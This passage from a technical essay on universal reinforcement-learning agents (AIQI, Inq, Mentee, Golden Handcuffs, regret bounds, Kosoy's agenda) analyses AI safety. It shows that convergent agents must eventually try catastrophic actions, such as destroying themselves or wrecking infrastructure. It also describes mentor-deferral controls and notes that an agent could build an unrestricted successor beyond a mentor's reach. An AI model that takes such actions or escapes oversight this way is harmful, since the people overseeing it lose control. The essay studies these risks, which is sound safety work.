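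These are weak tests of the theory. A planning horizon of 6 steps is far below the 459 that γ = 0.99 would require, and exploring a grid well only requires visiting new cells. Thompson sampling's poor result may come mostly from the short planning horizon. The tests also don't address Sunehag and Hutter's objection to BayesExp, which seems to apply to Inq as well, because Inq values information whether or not it could lead to more reward. Inq also doesn't avoid dangerous experiments, a problem that led Inq's designers to develop Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor.

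### AIQI, an agent without a model of the environment

All the agents above represent possible environments and plan within them. Many practical methods are *model-free*, meaning they learn directly which actions lead to high reward. In 2026, Kim and Lee extended this approach to general environments with AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction).

Before each step, AIQI predicts the *return* of each available action, which is the discounted reward it would collect over the next H steps if it took that action and then followed its usual policy. With probability 1 − τ it takes the action with the highest predicted return, and otherwise it picks one at random. Like AIXI, it predicts with a Bayesian mixture, but its hypotheses are rules for predicting returns, whereas AIXI's are environments.

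The agent learns the true return of an action only H steps later, so recent returns are always missing from its records. Kim and Lee solve this by adding a return to the record only at every Nth step, with N at least as large as H. To predict at any step, AIQI keeps N separate predictors, each with its own schedule. It also rounds returns down to one of M levels.

The main theorem is that, for any ε above zero, a suitable choice of H, M, N and τ makes AIQI's gap eventually settle at or below ε with probability 1. For example, when ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the conditions allow τ = 0.001, M = 1,000, H = 66 and N = 104. The theorem also covers discounts that fall faster than geometrically. It does not guarantee a gap of zero, because τ never falls to zero and AIQI therefore keeps making random mistakes.

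The proof also depends on constant exploration. Every action has a probability of at least τ divided by the number of actions, so AIQI has some chance of following any short plan by accident. As its predictions about its own behaviour become accurate, they must become accurate for these plans too. Choosing the action with the highest predicted return then improves the policy until little improvement is possible. But with two actions and the settings above, the proof relies on plans of 39 steps, each of which AIQI might follow with a probability as low as 10⁻¹²⁹. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and nothing in the proof suggests that convergence is fast.

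The theorem assumes a *grain of truth*, meaning that AIQI's hypotheses include the correct rule for predicting its returns. This condition is hard to satisfy because the returns depend on AIQI's policy, which in turn depends on its predictions. Kim and Lee satisfy it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random.

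An agent that learns only the value of its own behaviour can choose badly if a different controller acted before it. In one of Kim and Lee's examples, an episode gives a reward of 1 if the agent chooses action 1 at every step, 0 if it starts with action 1 and then deviates, and a small amount δ if it starts with any other action. After starting with action 1, the previous controller completed the sequence with probability only δ/2. AIQI therefore estimates that starting with action 1 is worth half as much as starting with another action, so it chooses another action first.

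They also tested a computable version on biased rock-paper-scissors, a three-card form of poker and a 4 × 4 grid, running each test eight times. With the same computing time, it did better than an approximation of AIXI that searches through possible futures, although that approximation can reach optimal performance with far more computation. These small tests used N = H, which left out the extra steps that the proof needs.

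Kim and Lee apply the same method of proof to Self-AIXI, an agent that learns a model of its own behaviour as well as one of the environment. The earlier proof that Self-AIXI converges relied on assumptions they consider unjustified. They add constant random exploration and prove convergence to within ε without those assumptions.

AIQI's second guarantee is that its value in the universal mixture also comes within ε of the highest possible value, given the history so far. Kim and Lee derive this from the first guarantee, and the same argument works for any agent whose gap settles at or below ε in every environment. The second guarantee concerns only the agent's late behaviour, so it doesn't imply a high Legg–Hutter score.

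## What does convergence cost when some mistakes cannot be undone?

The convergence guarantees in the previous section do not limit how much an agent may lose before it converges. An agent can meet them even after ruining its own prospects. Under mild conditions, a strongly optimal agent is certain to try whatever could ruin its prospects.

### Two things that convergence standards ignore

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* gives an extreme example in which an agent destroys itself at the first step and receives a reward of 0 at every later step, whatever it does. Its gap is zero from then on, as in any trap.

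Lattimore and Hutter noticed this problem when they defined the standard. They considered it unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with traps, including algorithms with well-known guarantees for finite Markov decision processes. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could even meet the weak standard by steering into traps, where the optimal policy is simple.

The second defect is that a finite period of bad behaviour, however long, does not affect whether an agent counts as strongly optimal. Suppose a strongly optimal agent with geometric discounting acts foolishly for a million steps and is then restarted with an empty memory. The rest of the environment is also a computable environment, because the original program and a finite list of past events are enough to compute it. The restarted agent therefore converges there too, even though almost all of the original discount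 weight lay in the million wasted steps. Lattimore and Hutter concede that in practice people usually care about more immediate behaviour.

These defects matter more if convergent agents can't be careful, as Aslanides (2017) argues in *AIXIjs*. In an uncertain environment with traps, an agent converges only if it explores so boldly that it eventually falls into them.

### Why a convergent agent tries everything

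Cohen and colleagues made this argument precise in their 2020 paper about curiosity and the cat, which is also the source of some of the definitions above. Their theorem relies on three more definitions.

A *context* is a set of finite histories, such as all those whose latest reward was 0. The agent is in the context whenever its history so far belongs to the set. A context is decidable if some program can determine, for every finite history, whether it belongs to the set.

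An *event* is a set of infinite histories, and it happens if the agent's entire history belongs to the set. "The agent presses the red button at some point" is an event. So is "the agent is rewarded only finitely often", although a finite history is never enough to determine whether it happens.

An event is *accessible infinitely often* if the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to cause it. More exactly, some decidable context must occur infinitely often, and there must be a computable deterministic policy for causing the event from that context. Each time the context occurs, following the policy for k steps must cause the event with probability at least ε, where k and ε > 0 are fixed. Otherwise, the event *becomes inaccessible*.

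Suppose a robot is always within five steps of a cliff, and each jump off it destroys the robot with probability 0.1. The context can be every possible history, the policy is to walk to the edge and jump, k is 6 and ε is 0.1. If somebody fences off the cliff at step 1,000 and nothing else can destroy the robot, destruction becomes inaccessible.

The theorem also needs the *No Heaven assumption*, that in the true environment the agent's value does not keep returning arbitrarily close to 1. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often. For example, if an environment gives a reward of 0 at every tenth step and 1 at all others, then with γ = 0.9 the value never rises above about 0.94, so the assumption holds.

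Under this assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove the Try Everything Lemma. From any decidable context that occurs infinitely often, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent follows every computable deterministic policy, for any chosen number of steps, infinitely often with probability 1. A plan here means one such policy followed for a chosen number of steps.

1. Suppose the agent has completed a plan n times. Define a second environment that is identical to the true one until the agent completes the plan once more, and that gives a reward of 1 for ever afterwards. It is computable because the true environment, the plan and the context are.
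2. Suppose the agent is one step short of completing the plan infinitely often but never takes the last step. Its history is then possible in both environments. In the second, taking the last step would be worth 1, while the agent's actual value stays below some smaller number. If that number is 0.94, the gap is at least 0.06 on every such occasion. It never goes to zero, so the agent isn't strongly optimal.
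3. A strongly optimal agent therefore cannot keep stopping one step short. With a one-step plan, it is one step short whenever the context occurs, so it must complete the plan infinitely often. With a two-step plan, it is one step short whenever it has just completed the first step, which it does infinitely often. The same reasoning extends to plans of any length.

One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question, since he might be missing out on something enormous every day. A strongly optimal agent has to jump to find out, and has to jump again if it survives.

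### Destroyed or incapacitated

The main theorem is that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event stays accessible, the agent follows the relevant plan infinitely often, and each attempt succeeds with probability at least ε, so with probability 1 some attempt succeeds. The robot at the unfenced cliff has about a 0.5% chance of surviving 50 jumps and no chance of surviving infinitely many.

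The event of most interest is the agent's own destruction. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destruction" undefined because the theorem holds for any definition. For instance, it could be defined as the set of histories that a particular person would describe as the agent's destruction.

They call an agent *incapacitated* if its destruction has become inaccessible. They argue that a person or an autopilot with no means of self-destruction must have lost most of its ability to act, and note that psychiatric hospitals regard even pens as dangerous. But the formal condition also covers agents that are merely well protected. If the robot's armour improves so that its first jump is fatal with probability 1/4, its second with probability 1/9, its third with probability 1/16 and so on, the robot has an even chance of surviving infinitely many jumps. The probability that a jump is fatal eventually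 falls below any fixed ε > 0, so if jumping is the only danger, the robot counts as incapacitated although it can do everything it could before.

The theorem also covers harm to things other than the agent. For example, if the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to wreck a power station, a strongly optimal agent will eventually wreck it, unless something removes those opportunities first.

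For weakly optimal agents, the theorem covers only opportunities that occur *regularly*, meaning in a fraction of steps that does not shrink to zero. Suppose a lever appears only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. A strongly optimal agent must pull it infinitely often, but a weakly optimal agent can ignore it forever, because even a large loss at those steps disappears from the average. If the lever appears at every tenth step, both agents must pull it.

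If the No Heaven assumption fails, the proof no longer shows that the agent must explore, because the second environment offers little more reward than the agent already gets. In principle, a designer could give an agent near-maximal rewards forever, and an agent built to recognise this could stop exploring, but that would amount to freezing its policy. The high rewards also wouldn't protect BayesExp, Thompson sampling or Inq, which try everything whether or not the assumption holds.

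Accepting a small permanent gap doesn't remove the problem either. The theorem doesn't directly cover Kim and Lee's more lenient standard, but the same proof works if the agent's value stays clearly below 1 − ε, where ε is now the permitted gap. Their agent, AIQI, tries every action anyway because it explores at a constant rate. With two actions and an exploration rate of 0.001, it has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of pressing a fatal button at each step, even when it predicts that pressing it is worthless.

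### How soon does it happen?

The theorem gives no time limit. If an agent takes a fatal action with probability 1/t at each step t from step one million onwards, it has a 10% chance of being alive at step ten million and a 0.1% chance at step one billion. It is certain to be destroyed eventually, even though its average lifetime is infinite. A designer who needs the agent for only a million steps might reasonably ignore the theorem.

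A sensible prior can also delay the danger, though perhaps by less than one would hope. Suppose Inq is almost sure that the cliff is fatal, but assigns a one-in-a-million probability to jumping having wonderful results, and a single jump would reveal which is true. The expected information gain from jumping is then about 0.000015, so with η = 1, once nothing more informative is left to try, Inq jumps about once in 68,000 steps. AIXI with the same beliefs would never jump if it could earn 0.5 by staying where it is, because it would estimate that jumping is worth only 0.000001.

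No universal prior can remove the danger for a strongly optimal agent, because the agent must meet the standard in every environment in the class, however small its weight. Removing the danger would require excluding environments from the class altogether. A reader commenting on Cohen's online post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, objected that we already know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so we can act well without exhaustive exploration. Cohen replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

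The proof does need the second environment to be in the class, and in a smaller class an agent can sometimes converge without trying everything. An optimistic agent, for example, only tests options that have high value in at least one environment it hasn't ruled out. But whoever chooses the smaller class must already know which dangerous experiments are pointless, which is much of what the agent was supposed to learn.

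Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, made a more practical objection in the same discussion. He argued that an agent with a good model of the world can explore where it is uncertain about the reward but confident that nothing irreversible will happen. People do this when they try a new food they may dislike but that almost certainly won't poison them. This seems a good description of sensible exploration. It is compatible with the theorem because an agent that explores only in this way loses the guarantee of convergence.

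### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen thinks exploration is unsafe and that an agent should leave it to a person or some other trusted entity. Cohen and colleagues designed an idealised agent called Mentee on this principle. Mentee usually takes the action with the highest expected reward under its beliefs, as AIXI does, but sometimes lets a mentor choose instead. The mentor need not be an expert, but the designers must trust it not to cause the harm they fear. It could be a pilot if the task is flying, or an existing agent that is safe but mediocre.

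The difficult part is deciding when to defer. Mentee has beliefs about the environment and about the mentor's policy, and it updates the latter only when the mentor acts. For each number of steps m, it calculates how much it would expect to learn about both by letting the mentor act for m steps. It defers with probability

β = Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min { 1, (η/m) × expected information gain }

where η is again a constant set by the designer. The sum covers the same lengths and starting times as Inq's. If η = 0.1 and Mentee expects a gain of 2 from one step of mentoring, for example, the one-step term adds 0.1 to the chance of deferring.

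This rule closely resembles Inq's, but Inq looks for the most informative plan, whereas Mentee counts only what it would learn from the mentor's likely actions. If Mentee is sure the mentor will not jump off the cliff, what it could learn by jumping adds nothing to β.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, Mentee's chance of deferring to the mentor goes to zero, as does any shortfall of Mentee's value below the mentor's. Both results assume that Mentee has a bounded horizon and that its hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

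The first result holds because Mentee, like Inq, has only a finite amount to learn. The second holds because Mentee always estimates its own value to be at least as high as the mentor's, and both estimates become accurate. Once both are within 0.01 of the truth, Mentee's value can be at most 0.02 below the mentor's.

Mentee may also become better than its mentor, which an agent that only imitates cannot expect to do. But Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that Mentee could still destroy itself through a bad generalisation while pursuing reward. The second theorem would still hold, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over in the same position, and a mentor in a trap does no better than Mentee. This benchmark is easier to reach safely than optimality, but an agent can meet either one after falling into a trap.

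The theorems also give no rate of convergence. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) bounds both total loss and the number of requests for help, but in a narrower class of environments.

A mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this where the mentor can recognise danger in time, since it interferes less with the agent. In a complicated world, though, a mentor may avoid a deadly sequence of actions only because it is elaborate and unfamiliar, and may fail to recognise the danger when another agent begins the sequence. Mentee does not need the mentor to judge another agent's plans, because it relies only on the mentor's own habits.

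### Mentee on a grid with traps

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid. Reward dispensers stood at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

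The agents planned the same way as in the earlier tests of Inq, but with twice as many samples of possible futures. Mentee considered 15¹⁰⁰ possible mentors, one for every way of assigning each cell a set of directions the mentor might move in.

Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and its own mentor. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor at about 6.7% of steps. It was sometimes slow to return to a dispenser after the mentor had led it away, partly because its planning was approximate.

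This confirms that deferring can work even when the mentor is poor at collecting reward. However, the mentor's perfect knowledge of the traps made the problem much easier. Cohen and colleagues also compared Mentee only with its mentor and with agents that are bound to explore, not with a plain Bayes-optimal agent, which would be the natural comparison.

A Bayes-optimal agent would probably have survived but collected almost no reward. All the agents began by believing that a cell was equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. Entering an unknown cell therefore risked an expected loss of 7.5 per step for ever, while even a dispenser yielded only 0.75 per step on average. The agent would have had good reason never to leave the cells it knew to be safe. Mentee overcomes this caution by watching the mentor cross other cells unharmed.

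### When caution is the mistake

A Bayes-optimal agent may explore early and then stop for good. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, with a prior probability of 1/2 that the improvement never comes. With γ = 0.9, trying the second action at the first step raises the average value from 0.5 to about 0.59, so the agent has to explore early. But if it tries again at step 100 and still gets 0, any later attempt has a value of at most about 0.46, so it stops trying. Given their theorem, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it judges the risk too great.

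Whether the agent stops at the right point depends on its prior. In the earlier door example, leaving the door closed saves the agent in one world but loses it half of the available reward in the other, and its history is the same in both. A dogmatic prior is designed to produce the same failure. If the prior probabilities of the two worlds were reversed, the agent would open the door at once, even in the world where this ends all reward.

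Wei Dai asked Cohen why the paper didn't recommend Bayes-optimality. Cohen replied that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety better than a convergent one, but not necessarily correctly, because almost any policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior. A mentor who knows that the door is safe can make the trade-off less severe by opening it for the agent, but an agent whose mentor never does so is no better off. Another participant found it hard to weaken asymptotic optimality without returning to the average standard, which is expected reward over a distribution of environments.

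Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose using an agent's Bayesian caution to decide when a mentor should act. The agent's true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent can gain little by trying something new but could lose a great deal. Whenever its estimate of the best available value falls to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the next action. Mentors also act at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

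This agent has a guarantee that Mentee lacks, which covers the steps at which the agent pursues reward. For any event that a short program can recognise from the history and the latest action, such as the first use of a certain tool, a large enough L ensures that the agent never causes the event before a mentor does. The proof uses environments that match everything seen so far and then give −L for ever once the event has occurred. If these environments would have a weight of 1/1,000 after some action and L is 10,000, the value of that action is at most about −9, so the agent won't choose it. These environments are the opposite of the second environment in the Try Everything Lemma, where the untried plan leads to heaven and the agent must try it.

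The required L doubles with each additional bit in the event's description, and a larger L makes the agent defer to a mentor more often. Ebtekar and Cohen bound the expected number of steps at which low value triggers this deferral by L × ln(1/w(μ)) / (1 − γ). With L = 10,000, γ = 0.99 and a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ on the true environment, the bound is about 69 million steps.

The agent avoids harmless novelties as well as dangerous ones. If outperforming every mentor would itself be a simple new event, the agent may never do it. The agent might also build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor who later took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

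## Can a bound on total loss serve as a better standard?

Asymptotic optimality compares an agent with an informed agent that takes over in the same position, so an agent that has already ruined its prospects can still pass. A more demanding comparison is with an informed agent that has been in charge since step 1. The *regret* of a policy after T steps is the expected reward it has lost by that comparison:

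regret(T) = (highest expected total reward that any policy can earn in μ in T steps) − (expected total reward that the agent's policy earns in μ in T steps)

These totals are undiscounted, so a reward lost at step 1 counts as much as one lost at step 1,000,000, and an agent in a trap adds to its regret for as long as it stays there.

An agent that has to learn will lose some reward while learning, so we can't require zero regret. The usual requirement is *sublinear* regret, which means that regret(T)/T goes to zero as T grows. For example, an agent might lose 1,000 units of reward in its first million steps and 10,000 in its first hundred million. Its average loss per step falls from 0.001 to 0.0001 even though its total loss grows. A class of environments is *learnable* if a single policy has sublinear regret in every environment in the class.

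Researchers summarise regret over a class of environments in two ways. *Worst-case regret* is the regret in whichever environment is worst for the policy, and *Bayesian regret* is the average over a prior. The best attainable total in each environment doesn't depend on what the agent does, so Bayesian regret ranks policies by their average total reward, as an undiscounted version of the average standard would. It also adds a zero point by measuring how far the policy falls short of an agent that knows from the start which environment it is in.

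### How much regret does learning cost?

The simplest learning problem is the *multi-armed bandit*, a row of slot machines that each pay out with a fixed but unknown probability. Suppose there are two machines whose probabilities differ by a small amount Δ. Telling them apart takes roughly 1/Δ² plays, and each play of the worse machine loses Δ on average, so the agent loses about 1/Δ before it finds the better one. An agent that never finds it loses at most ΔT over T plays. The loss is small when Δ is large, because the agent soon finds the better machine, and when Δ is tiny, because the choice hardly matters. The loss is greatest in between, at Δ = 1/√T, where both amounts equal √T. Over a million plays, the worst case is a difference of 0.001 and a loss of about 1,000 rewards.

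With K slot machines, worst-case regret over T steps is at least of order √(KT), as Leike and colleagues note in their paper on Thompson sampling. For a Markov decision process with S situations and A actions, the lower bound is of order √(DSAT), where D is the *diameter*, the expected number of steps the agent needs to travel between the two situations that are furthest apart. If we ignore constant factors, the bound for ten slot machines is about 3,200 rewards in a million steps, or 0.3%. For a process with 100 situations, four actions and a diameter of 20, it is about 89,000, or 9%, and the share falls below 1% only after about 80 million steps.

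A ranking of agents by regret can reverse as their lifetime grows. In an earlier example, one machine always paid 0.99, and one of 100 others always paid 1 while the rest never paid. The agent that is best on average never searches, so it loses 0.01 per step. An agent that tries the unknown machines one at a time loses about 50 before it finds the one that pays, and nothing after that. After 100 steps, the agent that never searches has lost 1 and the searcher about 50. Their losses are equal after roughly 5,000 steps, and after a million the agent that never searches has lost 10,000. Leike and colleagues use a similar example to show how badly Thompson sampling can do on average over a prior.

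Low regret can also require an action that the agent knows is poor. Suppose only one of 100 machines pays out, and the agent can use a turn to read a sign that identifies it. The agent misses one reward by reading the sign, but about 50 by searching. Optimistic agents and Thompson sampling never read the sign, because the best policy for each possible environment is to go straight to the right machine. *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2017) reports that Lattimore and Szepesvári found this flaw in a more complicated kind of bandit. It adds that the flaw went unnoticed because it doesn't occur in the problems that theorists usually study.

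### A loss that no learning can prevent

All these rates assume that the agent can go on trying things. Now take the earlier two-button problem in which the first press fixes the reward at 1 or 0 for ever. Call the environment that rewards pressing left X, and the one that rewards pressing right Y. Nothing the agent sees before its first press distinguishes X from Y, so it presses left with the same probability p in both. Its expected regret after T steps is then

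- (1 − p) × T in X
- p × T in Y

The regrets in the two environments add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. Tossing a coin gives exactly T/2 in both. The agent has no decisions left after the first press, so more learning, computing power or time cannot reduce the regret. The class of all computable environments contains both X and Y, so it is not learnable.

The door from an earlier section, with a reward of 1/2 per step outside and either 1 or 0 per step forever behind it, leads to the same conclusion. Each step outside adds 1/2 to the regret if the door is good, and each step inside adds 1/2 if the door is bad. After T steps, the regrets in the two worlds add up to T/2 no matter when the agent opens the door, so the larger is at least T/4. No policy therefore has sublinear worst-case regret, although any policy that eventually opens the door is asymptotically optimal.

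Whether a loss counts as regret also depends on how we divide up the agent's uncertainty. If X and Y each have a prior probability of 1/2, every policy has an expected total reward of T/2 and a Bayesian regret of T/2. Suppose we replace them with a single environment in which a fair coin, tossed after the first press, decides whether that press was the right one. Every policy still has an expected total reward of T/2, but its regret is zero, because even an agent that knows this environment perfectly cannot predict the coin. The agent's prospects are the same in both cases, and the regret differs only because we no longer describe the unknown fact as something the agent could have known.

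### Environments that forgive mistakes

Sublinear regret is possible only if one excludes traps. Leike and colleagues do this with a condition called *recoverability*. It concerns two agents that both act optimally from step t onwards. Until then, one has also acted optimally, while the other has followed an arbitrary policy. An environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values goes to zero as t grows, even if the second agent followed the worst policy.

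An environment with a trap violates this condition, because the second agent may be in the trap. A bandit satisfies it, because earlier plays don't affect later rewards. Between these extremes, whether the condition holds depends on the discounting. Suppose a mistake puts the agent five steps without reward away from a place that gives a reward of 1 at every step. With γ = 0.9, the agent always loses about 41% of the value by having to return, whatever its age, so the environment is not recoverable.

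The loss from a detour shrinks if the effective horizon grows. Leike and colleagues suggest giving step t the weight e^(−√t)/√t. The 1% horizon is then about 940 steps at step 10,000, where the same five-step detour loses about 2.5% of the value. At step one million, the horizon is about 9,200 steps and the detour loses about 0.25%. With any growing horizon, a finite process is recoverable if the agent can always get back to the situations that matter, even if the agent sees only part of its situation.

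### From convergence to sublinear regret

Leike's theorem connects convergence with total loss. It shows that a policy's regret is sublinear if the true environment is recoverable, the policy is asymptotically optimal in mean there, and the discounting meets three conditions. Every step must have positive weight, the weights must never increase, and the effective horizon must grow more slowly than the agent's age.

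1. Take any rival policy, including one that knows μ and aims for the highest plain total. By recoverability, the best value still attainable at a late step is on average almost the same whether the rival or the agent has been acting until then.
2. The agent's own value is on average close to the best attainable from its position, because it converges in mean. The rival's value can't be higher than the best attainable from the rival's position. From some step t₀ onwards, the rival's expected value is therefore at most a small ε above the agent's.
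3. Values have to be turned into plain totals. With geometric discounting, a reward contributes a share 1 − γ to the value at its own step, (1 − γ)γ to the value one step earlier, and so on. These shares add up to nearly 1, so the sum of the values over m steps is close to the sum of the rewards. The errors come only from the beginning and the end. A similar argument works for any weights that never increase.
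4. The regret after m steps is then at most

t₀ + ε × (m − t₀ + 1) + H × (1 + ε)/(1 − ε)

where H is the effective horizon at step m, leaving out a share ε of the weight. Suppose t₀ is 10,000 and ε is 0.01, with the growing horizon described above. After a million steps, the bound is about 29,300 rewards, or 2.9%. After a hundred million, it is about 1.1%. Choosing a smaller ε, with a later t₀, brings the share as close to zero as one likes.

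The conditions on discounting rule out cases in which an agent converges in mean but keeps losing reward. If every tenth step had weight zero, an agent could waste all of those steps without lowering its value, and so lose a tenth of the available reward forever. If the horizon grew in proportion to the agent's age, as it does with weights of 1/(t(t + 1)), the agent could keep exploring for a fixed share of its steps and still converge in mean.

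Thompson sampling converges in mean, so it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment that its prior includes. Any countable class of recoverable environments is therefore learnable. Such classes can be much larger than bandits or finite Markov decision processes, but the theorem is correspondingly weak. The theorem gives no rate, because nobody knows t₀ in advance. Wasting the first million steps adds at most a million to the regret, which doesn't affect whether it is sublinear, so Leike and colleagues remark that an optimal agent can be arbitrarily lazy. They would prefer a guarantee for a finite number of steps, but think one is probably impossible without further assumptions.

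Sublinear regret doesn't imply convergence in return. The earlier agent that presses the wrong button only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on has lost six rewards after a million steps, but its gap never settles at zero. This agent is excellent for most purposes, so a standard that allows its increasingly rare mistakes seems more sensible here than one that doesn't.

Leike also points out that without recoverability, even an agent that knows μ can have linear regret. Suppose it must choose between a reward of 0.5 for ever and a reward of 1 for ten steps followed by 0 for ever. With γ = 0.9, the agent takes the second option because its value is 0.65, compared with 0.5 for the first. Its regret after T steps is T/2 − 10. The choice is still optimal under the agent's discounting, which gives most weight to the near future. Regret over a long period is a fair test only of an agent that is supposed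 to care about the whole period.

### Kosoy's case for regret bounds

In 2018 the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy set out the *learning-theoretic agenda*, a programme to build a mathematical theory of agents that could support proofs about the safety of AI systems. She wants a regret bound strong and general enough to serve as the definition of intelligence. If the reward correctly represents what people want, such a bound also limits how far the agent can fall short of what they want.

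Kosoy lets the discount factor approach 1, instead of fixing it and letting time pass. Her definition covers a family of policies, one for each γ. A class of environments is learnable in her sense if, for some such family, the following holds in every environment μ in the class:

V*(μ) − V(π_γ, μ) → 0 as γ → 1

Both values are measured from step 1. If the agent can correct a wrong press immediately, the loss is 1 − γ, which is 0.1 for γ = 0.9 and 0.001 for γ = 0.999. If the first press is final, the loss is at least one half in one of the two environments, however close γ is to 1. Under this standard, an agent may still waste its first million steps, but only if γ is so close to 1 that those steps carry almost none of the total weight. Asymptotic optimality with a fixed γ allows this waste even when those steps carry almost all of the weight.

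Kosoy argues that doing well on average over a prior cannot explain what intelligence achieves. Humans evolved in a narrow range of prehistoric conditions, yet later landed on the moon. Intelligent agents also tend to outcompete agents that rely on instinct. Both facts are easier to understand if intelligence works in all or most environments of some broad kind. People who worry about a hostile AI also worry that it would succeed in this universe, and good average performance over imaginary universes doesn't establish that it would.

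Kosoy also distrusts the average standard because of what she calls "Bayesian paranoia", which is the problem of the dogmatic prior again. Her example is an agent that never lifts its left arm because it finds it plausible that doing so leads to hell. She suspects that rationality includes some optimism, and notes that optimism has worked well in the past. Early experimenters with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions arguably couldn't have ruled out that they would destroy the world, but science had few other ways to advance.

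But she accepts that no agent can have sublinear regret in all computable environments. Her agenda therefore needs an assumption that excludes enough traps to make learning possible and is still true of the real world.

### The dispute over traps

A critic in the online discussion of the agenda objected that people avoid traps by thinking and not just by learning. Humanity restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer and has so far avoided nuclear war without first experiencing either catastrophe. The critic thought that principles of reasoning generalise better than learning theory can prove.

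Kosoy replied that by "learning" she meant only that the agent doesn't know its environment at the start, so it can reason in any way. She then proposed an assumption about the world, based on the fact that evolution never produced a gene that destroyed all life in billions of years. This suggests that such destruction is hard to cause. Perhaps the world has layers, and what an agent learns in one layer is enough to explore the next one safely. Evolution prepared humanity as a whole in this way, and humanity's knowledge now prepares each individual.

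The survival of life in general did not reassure the critic, because most species have gone extinct and foreseeable technology could kill nearly all humans. The critic also argued that we can't fully explore the layer we are in now, since that would include starting nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence. Kosoy answered that she meant the opposite. We already know enough to avoid nuclear war, and she wanted to describe the kind of world in which agents reliably gain such knowledge before they reach the trap. She added that existing algorithms don't try everything either. For example, Thompson sampling never tests an action that its beliefs already rule out as a good one.

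The critic then asked about less certain beliefs. Suppose an agent assigns 5% probability to worlds where nuclear war is beneficial, perhaps because it removes other dangerous technology for a long time. Thompson sampling would start a war in about one run out of 20. If that belief never changed, war would be more likely than not within 14 runs. Kosoy expected the agent to drop the hypothesis before this happened, because if war were so beneficial, keeping the peace should do noticeably badly, and the agent would see that it doesn't.

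Her answer works if the dangerous hypothesis makes testable predictions about peacetime, but fails if it differs from the others only in what it predicts will follow a war. The door and the dogmatic threat are both of the second kind, so observation from a safe distance can't refute them.

Kosoy also sketched a prior that would build in optimism. It multiplies the universal weight of each environment by e^(−β × loss), where β sets the strength of the optimism. The loss is how far a slightly imperfect learner would fall short of the optimum in that environment. With β = 10, an environment where the learner loses 0.5 keeps 0.7% of its original weight, while one where it loses 0.01 keeps about 90%. The prior and the learner's behaviour depend on each other, so they have to be found together.

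The critic called this a hack, because the agent would assume without reason that the world is favourable to it. They compared it to expecting things to end up lower than they started without a theory of gravity. They thought a real theory should start from the features of our universe that make traps avoidable: physical laws are the same everywhere, the effects of an action are mostly local and fade with time, and small systems often resemble large ones, so an agent can use the small ones as models. Kosoy found these principles reasonable, and thought several of them amounted to assuming that the environment is effectively reversible as long as nobody disturbs it too much.

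### Should either button be ruled out?

The disagreement was sharpest over a version of the two buttons. One button leads to heaven and the other to hell, there is no way to check which is which, and anyone who doesn't choose within a minute goes to hell. Kosoy asked what assumption would rule out at least one of the two possible worlds, since no learnable class can contain both.

The critic would exclude neither, and thinks the agent should give up on asymptotic optimality and maximise expected utility under a fixed prior, as AIXI does. In the critic's view, convergence guarantees may be appropriate for limited optimisation problems, but not for steering a civilisation.

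Kosoy conceded that one could settle for algorithms that approach Bayes-optimality, but thought this would be a mistake. Besides her argument about explanation, she argued that for some learnable classes, known algorithms come close to Bayes-optimal behaviour with a feasible amount of computation. She suspected that this is impossible in general when there are traps, though she had no proof at the time.

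The critic answered her question about why intelligence works in our world by pointing to evolution, which selects the priors that do well and so leaves animals with suitable ones. An animal could then succeed by maximising average performance, with no guarantee of doing well in other worlds. But the critic granted that it is remarkable that a simple prior does well in our universe, and that Bayesian theory doesn't explain this for agents with limited computing power.

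This concession brings the two positions closer. Kosoy needs a class of environments that leaves out the wrong traps, and the critic needs a prior that gives them little weight. Either choice requires knowledge of our world that learning theory alone can't supply. The T/2 argument favours the critic as long as the class includes both buttons. Kosoy has the stronger argument about priors, since calling a prior good doesn't explain what makes it good, and a regret bound at least provides a test.

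She has stated that test in terms of averages. In the discussion of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, she argued that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit for some natural prior. She thinks this is also true of deep learning systems in practical use, although nobody can yet describe the right prior or the rate. A prior that gives substantial weight to both button worlds fails this test, because every policy has high Bayesian regret under it.

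### Borrowing knowledge from an advisor

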